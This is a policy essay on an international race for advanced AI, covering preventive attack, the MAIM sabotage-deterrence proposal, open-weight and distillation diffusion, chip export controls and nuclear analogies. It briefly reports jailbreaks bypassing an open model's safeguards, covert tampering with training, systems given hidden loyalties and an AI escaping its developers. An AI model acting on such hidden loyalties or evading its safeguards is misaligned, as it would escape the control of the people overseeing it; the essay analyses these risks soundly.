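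A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger when the rival isn't about to attack. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded that a preventive war over AGI was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits Copeland's theory, since a state with a monopoly has the most to lose and probably the best means of attack. On this account, an America that had AGI and saw China about to catch up would be at least as dangerous as the more familiar threat of a desperate China striking American laboratories.

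Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises RAND's analysis of what the risk depends on:

- how large, sudden and lasting the shift in power will be
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- how certain leaders are that a stronger rival would attack them or make extreme demands

The danger of sabotage or war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and give whoever builds it first a lasting military advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports signs of this in RAND's exercises on AGI crises, where participants who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

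Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues think a government that could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Policymakers' disbelief is also a poor safeguard because it will weaken as AI improves.

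Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he admits that the American government has less influence over such claims than AI companies do, which attract investment by promising a revolution. Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and try to put them to better use, in which case sabotage would interrupt research that China hoped to steal.

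### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. American companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories more than Chinese companies do, because export controls already keep many of the best chips out of China. Chinese leaders who feared losing the race might therefore think a blockade would hurt the United States more than China.

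But an attack on chip factories would take a long time to have its full effect, because it would stop the supply of new chips without disabling the ones already running in American data centres. China would gain most by attacking years before an intelligence explosion, when it would have the least evidence that one was coming. An attack during an intelligence explosion would probably come too late.

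A war over Taiwan could also begin for other reasons and then spread to AI. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of a war. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. He also thinks the fear of hidden cyberattacks could make both sides slightly less willing to start a complicated operation, since neither could be sure its own systems would work.

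### Nuclear decisions under pressure

Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, even if AI makes one look more promising. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other might strike first. A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to launch them early, and its rival knows this and has the same reason. Faster weapons and many AI-generated warnings would leave both governments less time to check whether an attack was really coming.

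In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A very good AI system might have reached the same conclusion, perhaps faster. But Rendall and colleagues warn that systems short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively, pick up biases from human data, and be easy for an enemy to manipulate.

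In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that was falling behind might break such a rule. Even if both states follow it, a president can make the final decision while relying entirely on an AI system's account of what is happening.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that would consider sabotage anyway might be able to use the threat of it to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time.

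The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's project before the project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

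A state that saw a threatening project would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed:

1. Spy on the project to find out what it is doing.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders degrade a training run.
3. Attack its data centres openly with cyberweapons.
4. Attack the data centres or their power supply physically.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways for states to make this process safer. Governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They would avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival felt it had to strike before the defences were finished. Eventually, inspections could replace some of the spying.

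For MAIM to work, a state has to detect a dangerous project in time, be able to damage it, and convince its rival that it will. It also has to leave the rival alone if the rival holds back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), presents the argument from China's side. In this account, China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, so it acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war.

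### Could a state see the danger in time?

Satellites can find a huge data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can produce a sudden leap. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though it used less infrastructure than leading American models. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may happen too fast for spies to report, and that research is scattered across many companies and sites. Spying can make matters worse, since an agent checking on a rival's progress can also steal the research.

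Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms. Suppose it watches 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous, and has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the errors, but a state that fears a fast breakthrough may not dare to wait.

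Hendrycks and Khoja rightly answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But states following MAIM would also prepare more ways to attack and treat sabotage as legitimate self-defence, which would make a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worried that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design the next generation without people. If that proved too late, they say, inspections would allow states to choose an earlier line.

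Such a line is harder to find now than when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated AI research, but people still direct the work, so it may not have crossed theirs. An outside government would have to decide how much human direction is enough to keep a company below the line, and even METR's published reports leave out most of the information it would need.

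### Could it do enough damage?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to sabotage. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

If companies and governments improve their cyber defences, only violent ways of sabotaging a rival's AI project may remain. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem because states have good reasons to improve those defences anyway. Measures that stop criminals from copying a model's weights would also make it harder for a foreign government to spoil the model's training.

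RAND's advice on preventing attacks is almost the opposite of MAIM's. RAND recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop American AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a strategy on this resilience, in which the United States would prepare to survive whatever the race brings instead of trying to win it or slow it down.

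Resilience makes small attacks less useful, which should discourage them. But it could also convince a frightened rival that only a very large attack would work, or that it had to attack before the new data centres were ready. Whether resilience or vulnerability is safer depends on how desperate the rival is. If China's leaders think they can live with coming second, resilience is clearly better. If they think an American superintelligence would destroy their state, being able to stop the project might reassure them. Mueller doubts, though, that the United States could make its large, privately owned AI industry vulnerable enough for that.

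### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that even a believable threat to destroy a state's AI project may not deter the state from pursuing it. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try.

A short calculation makes the objection clearer. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* the value of completing it, and *K* the extra cost of trying and failing. If holding back is worth 0, racing is worth

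$$(1-q)V - qK.$$

The threat deters only if *K* is larger than *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the extra loss has to exceed a quarter of the value of success, and if it works half the time, the loss has to exceed the whole value. If *K* is zero, even a small chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

*K* includes the money spent on the project and the damage from any wider conflict that follows. *K* may be large, but MAIM assumes that *V* is enormous, because a state that didn't expect superintelligence to bring dominance would have little reason to sabotage a rival's project. The same expectation gives the rival a strong reason to continue despite the threat of sabotage, so the threat is a weak deterrent.

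Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a rival determined to race. Threats against especially risky methods might steer it towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know that it was determined to race. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a much weaker argument that it would stop one. Hendrycks and Khoja do believe, however, that in practice no state would press on against such a response.

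Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because a project that has broken down is no threat, whoever broke it. That is true if the project breaks down completely. But if a state relies on punishment to raise *K*, the victim has to know who did it and believe that the punishment will continue if the victim tries again.

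The victim would also have trouble deterring the sabotage. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly exchange attacks on AI projects with the leader, because the leader would lose more. To deter China from attacking its laboratories, the United States might have to threaten something outside the AI industry, and any such threat would make a general war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja think it is useful to be somewhat vague about the line a rival must not cross. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and nobody has tested them. But everyone understands that switching off a country's power is hostile, while training new models is routine for companies. Their governments would probably see an attack on a model as unprovoked.

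### Would holding back be rewarded?

A threat can persuade a state to stop its AI project only if the state also expects that its rival won't attack it anyway or continue its own project in secret. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, since each side would be safest if it continued while the other stopped. A state with agents inside a rival's laboratory could also gain by disrupting ordinary research, and could blame the disruption on an equipment failure.

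Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Washington and Beijing could each make this argument about the other while continuing their own projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is verification. They think governments have little reason to accept inspections now but might prefer them to a contest of sabotage. A reliable way to detect and stop cheating could also make an agreement believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the great powers pursue restraint more directly, by reassuring each other and building resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Reassurance alone may not convince a rival that expects to lose everything. But if MAIM works only once states have inspections and a shared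 understanding of what is dangerous, those states would already have much of what they need for an agreement.

### What would an attack leave behind?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists and studied Iraqi documents, found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without an organised weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started one in secret and gave it far more people and money. Defenders of the raid say it closed off the quickest route to plutonium, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Estimates of how much longer it needed at that point range from about a year to several years. Defeat in that war and international inspections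 stopped the programme.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. It probably ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that such sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka disagreed, because inspectors' records showed that Iran's output of enriched uranium had kept rising. She thought the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its programme.

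Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in a 2015 agreement, after years of sanctions and negotiation. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites in June 2025. Fifteen years after the discovery of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Natanz, the US government evidently did not think sabotage had ended the threat from Iran's nuclear program.

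Both cases were also easier than the rivalry MAIM is meant to cover. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker than the states that attacked them. China could rebuild faster than either and could retaliate against American territory.

An AI programme would probably recover from an attack more quickly than a nuclear one. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, so it will receive as many in the coming year as it has now. If an attack destroyed 90% of the stock but deliveries continued, and the country had somewhere to put the new chips, it would regain its old total in about eleven months. It could also give every surviving chip to its leading project. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, so an attack that destroyed three-quarters of the country's chips might leave that project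 with as many as before.

The delay would be much longer if the attacker also destroyed the chip factories, but researchers would still know how to build the models. A model's weights are a large computer file, and its owner can keep copies in several places, so an attack on the data centres would not erase them.

### What would it do to the search for safety?

A few months' delay could help if researchers spent it on alignment. But they would need compute, and a government under attack would probably give whatever compute was left to the people building weapons or the next model. It would probably also classify the research and shut out independent evaluators. Rushing to finish before the next attack would make both sides less careful.

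Covert sabotage could also make a dangerous AI system harder to understand. Stuxnet worked because the operators thought their equipment was behaving normally. Similarly, an intruder who tampered with the training of an advanced AI system might give it faults that nobody noticed. The developers might later mistake the effects of sabotage for an alignment failure, or an alignment failure for sabotage.

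War would also worsen the other problems of governing AI. Governments would take control of companies and tell the public less, which would concentrate power. Open-weight models would remain available to criminals, and the loss of Taiwanese chip factories would make computing power scarce everywhere, including in countries outside the race.

### Could a crisis lead to common rules?

A bad enough fright might persuade governments to accept limits they now reject. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the Soviet Union also concluded that it had backed down because it was weaker, and by about 1970 it had built enough long-range missiles to match the American force.

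If an AI system escaped from its developers and damaged both countries, their governments would have a common danger to discuss. But sabotage or a war over Taiwan would give each side reason to blame the other, and the loser would have a strong reason to hide its next project.

Even after a shared accident, the rival governments would need to tell the truth about what had happened, and a channel for reporting AI incidents would help only if officials already trusted it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 left the American and Soviet governments standing and able to negotiate. The next crisis might not, so waiting for a disaster to create the will for an agreement would be reckless.

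## Can a state keep control of advanced AI for decades?

A state that won the race, or wrecked its rivals' projects, would still have to stop the technology from spreading. It might try to stay at the frontier, always having the best systems, or it might try to keep a particular capability to itself, so that nobody else could ever build, say, an AI able to break into power grids. Staying at the frontier is much easier. A state could do it for decades while everyone else acquired each of its capabilities a year later, but that would be little protection against a terrorist who needed only a year-old model.

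### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first public closed model to score as high on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. There is no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

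The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute used its own tests and found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

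The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger, because companies have stronger models they haven't released, and open models often do worse on real work than on benchmarks. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

China is much further behind in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site probably has as much computing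 power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

### Why is the gap in models so much smaller?

Chinese companies have a seventh of the compute. If more compute and better methods together make leading systems nine times more powerful each year, Chinese companies using the same methods should be ln 7 / ln 9 ≈ 0.89 years behind, or nearly 11 months. Moonshot's actual gap is less than a third of that.

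Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which Epoch's count by country leaves out. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that foreign data centres would give China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026. That is twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site.

American companies use most of their compute to serve hundreds of millions of customers and run many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and that only a small part paid for the final training of the models it released. A follower can skip most of the failed experiments by reading published research to see which ideas worked. It can also train its model on the leader's outputs.

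The compute gap still matters because compute limits how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI systems take over most AI research, a country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many of them. The leader might then pull further ahead even if its rival had an equally good model.

### Training keeps getting cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways, such as better designs, data and training methods, to reach the same capability with less compute. If this cuts the cost of a given capability to a third each year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years ($1 billion / 3⁵).

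Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The range makes a large difference over five years:

| Time to halve | Fall in cost each year | Cost of a $1 billion model after five years |
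|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $51 million |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $5.5 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $240,000 |

A later Epoch paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used a different method and found faster progress, though its estimate was broadly consistent with the earlier one. Chips are also getting cheaper. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the $4 million falls to about $1.1 million.

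Small developers may gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured improvement since 2012 came from methods that help much more at large scale, so a group with a few million dollars can't count on the same savings as a company with billions. The trend also can't continue forever, since a threefold fall each year would reduce the cost of the $1 billion model to 29 cents in twenty years. But a state that wanted to keep today's capabilities scarce would need the trend to end very soon.

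Running a model is cheap as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A government can't monitor every gaming computer the way it can monitor large data centres.

### Open release and distillation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it. A state could forbid its own companies to release weights, but the strongest open models now come from China, so the US government can't stop the spread alone. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December suggests that the US government isn't making much effort to stop it at home either.

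Open releases might become rarer even without a ban. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Somebody has to pay to train a model that others can use for free, and fewer companies will be willing to do that if a frontier model comes to cost tens of billions of dollars.

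Distillation lets a company copy some of the skills of a stronger model whose weights it can't get. The company sends that model a huge number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same skills through trial and error. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

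On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

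Moonshot says that the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 came from its own designs. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of K3.1 Pro, argues that the new model refutes the idea that Chinese companies depend on distillation, since it improved after American companies had tightened their defences. That shows distillation isn't the only source of improvement. But Moonshot could have gathered useful answers from American models before September, so the models it trains next will be a better test.

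Chinese researchers say that American companies now add a statistical fingerprint to their models' text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek's own researchers discussed the effect in October and estimated that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation stopped completely. This is useful evidence because DeepSeek's staff had little reason to exaggerate in private. Even so, a nine-month lead would be far from permanent.

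### Theft and departing staff

A thief who copied the weights would get the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to attack an AI company and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND considered level 5 impossible at present. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, for example, were not meant to stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

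A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Companies can limit how fast data leaves their data centres. At one megabyte per second, copying the model out would take nearly twelve days, which gives guards a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit helps against hackers, but it helps less against an administrator who can change it.

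Stolen weights go out of date, so a rival that wanted to keep up with the leader would have to steal a new model every few months or learn to build its own. But to keep a dangerous capability secret, a state would have to prevent every theft of a model that had it, for as long as the capability remained dangerous.

People also carry knowledge with them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. But most people who change jobs break no law. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. A government could forbid such moves, but it might lose more talent than it kept. The United States detained the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen for five years on suspicion of communism, then let him leave in 1955 for China, where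 he led the missile programme. Strict rules would also not affect most of China's researchers. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

### Can export controls hold back the chips?

Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so the United States has a better chance of controlling them than of controlling ideas or files. But Chinese companies have obtained banned chips through smugglers or rented them in other countries.

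The largest current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

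Renting chips was legal, and it became more popular after a crackdown on smuggling about a year ago. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way, Parekh writes, and the rented chips were vital for training Kimi K3. The Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule on 19 November 2026. Its export-control bureau said the rule covers "super intelligence (SI) chips", its term for AI chips in general (BIS 2026).

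According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

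Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. If the rule works, it will remove much more computing power than any single Chinese data centre provides. But customers can hide behind other companies, and officials will have to check who really uses thousands of machines in a dozen countries. The rule also scrapped an unenforced Biden-era control on exports of model weights, so the American government is restricting chips more tightly while relying on case-by-case orders for models.

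China's other option is to make its own chips. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a serious bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, the figure would rise to only about 11%. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced manufacturing by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip to use this method won't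 arrive until 2030.

These estimates are good evidence that the United States can keep a large lead in compute for several years, but weak evidence about whether it will still have one in 2045. Export controls have guaranteed Chinese companies a market for domestic chips and given Beijing a strong reason to pay for them. Parekh adds that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it would stop selling to China. Once China has a complete supply chain of its own, Washington will no longer be able to limit its compute with export controls.

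### Does falling cost help the leader too?

Cheaper training spreads capabilities, but it also lets the leader do more with its larger budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes both effects. Greater efficiency gives more people access to a given capability (the access effect) and improves what each developer can build with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute should therefore stay ahead and discover dangerous capabilities first.

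Suppose one developer can spend $10 billion on a training run and another $100 million, and that the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year. The leader can build a dangerous capability as soon as its cost drops to $10 billion. The follower can build it when the cost drops to $100 million, which happens ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years later. Both can do three times as much with their money each year, so the leader's advantage stays the same, but the follower still gets the dangerous capability.

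Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use such a head start to prepare. For example, if a new model can find software flaws, trusted people can use it to repair them before criminals have a similar model. But copying makes the head start much shorter than 4.2 years, as Anthropic's recent experience with cyber capabilities shows.

The security teams that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, anyone could download Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks on its own. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu,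 but CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.3 had unusually strong cyber capabilities for an open-weight model.

Five months was enough time to find many software flaws but not to fix them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review of Anthropic's public records, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

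A head start therefore helps most when defenders can act within a few months. Software companies can send out a fix within days of writing it. Developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to billions of people takes far longer. A six-month lead would do little against terrorists who used AI to design a new disease, unless governments had already stockpiled protective equipment and built vaccine factories.

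### Why did nuclear weapons spread so slowly?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only from 1945 to 1949, but the bomb then spread much more slowly than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine.

Secrecy about the design doesn't explain this. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no nuclear weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They had a credible design within about three years. Getting the material is much harder. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on producing uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

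A state that wanted the material for nuclear weapons usually had to build large plants that others could find. Many states also gave up the option of building these weapons because they had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or because they relied on American protection and feared losing it. American pressure ended nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea in the 1970s and in Taiwan in 1988.

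| What slowed the bomb | How far AI is similar |
|---|---|
| Scarce material | Partly. Few companies can make the best chips, but copying a finished model takes no scarce material. |
| Visible plants | Partly. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but not what they compute, and older capabilities need much smaller sites. |
| Treaties | Hardly at all. No treaty limits which AI systems a state may build. |
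| Alliances | Partly. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, but American allies also want AI of their own. |

Perhaps the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the amount of material needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, a figure that has hardly changed in decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Almost nobody has a peaceful use for a bomb, but companies, hospitals and schools everywhere want capable AI, so a ban on spreading it would have to overcome enormous commercial demand.

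Alliances might also do less to limit the spread of advanced AI than they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A country under American nuclear protection doesn't need its own weapons as long as it trusts Washington to defend it, but a country that relies on American AI has to trust Washington to keep supplying it. The June 2026 order that stopped all foreigners from using Anthropic's best models gave allies a good reason to develop or download their own.

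Building the newest frontier model is the part of AI most like building a nuclear bomb, because it takes scarce chips, huge sites and a lot of money. Controlling last year's capabilities is more like controlling the bomb's design, which did not stay secret for long.

### Could a state lose control from within?

Even if a state kept its AI from foreigners, it would have to remain stable for decades. If it had a 2% chance each year of losing control through theft, a coup or a bad government, it would have a 55% chance of keeping control for thirty years. If the annual risk were 5%, that chance would fall to 21%.

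American policy can change completely after an election, as it did when Trump cancelled Biden's AI reporting rules. At least seven more presidential elections would take place over thirty years. Policy can also change for diplomatic reasons under the same president. ABC News reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

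A state may not last for decades. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Moving all the warheads to Russia took until 1996 and required a great deal of American money. Officials could count the warheads, but if a state with advanced AI broke up, they would find it much harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model.

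The people who run the systems might also take over the state. The sultans of Egypt relied on an army of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years. A government that depended on a few engineers to operate its AI would face a similar danger, particularly if those engineers could give the systems hidden loyalties. Splitting control among several agencies would make a takeover harder, but more people could then leak the weights.

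Officials could lose control of advanced AI without anyone planning a takeover, by coming to depend on systems they can't check. Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and its faults made money seem to vanish from local branches. Managers trusted the system over the people who ran the branches, and British courts convicted more than 900 branch operators before the mistake came to light. Horizon was an ordinary program that experts could eventually examine. An AI system that managed budgets or selected military targets might be much harder to examine, and officials might have no staff left who could do the work without it.

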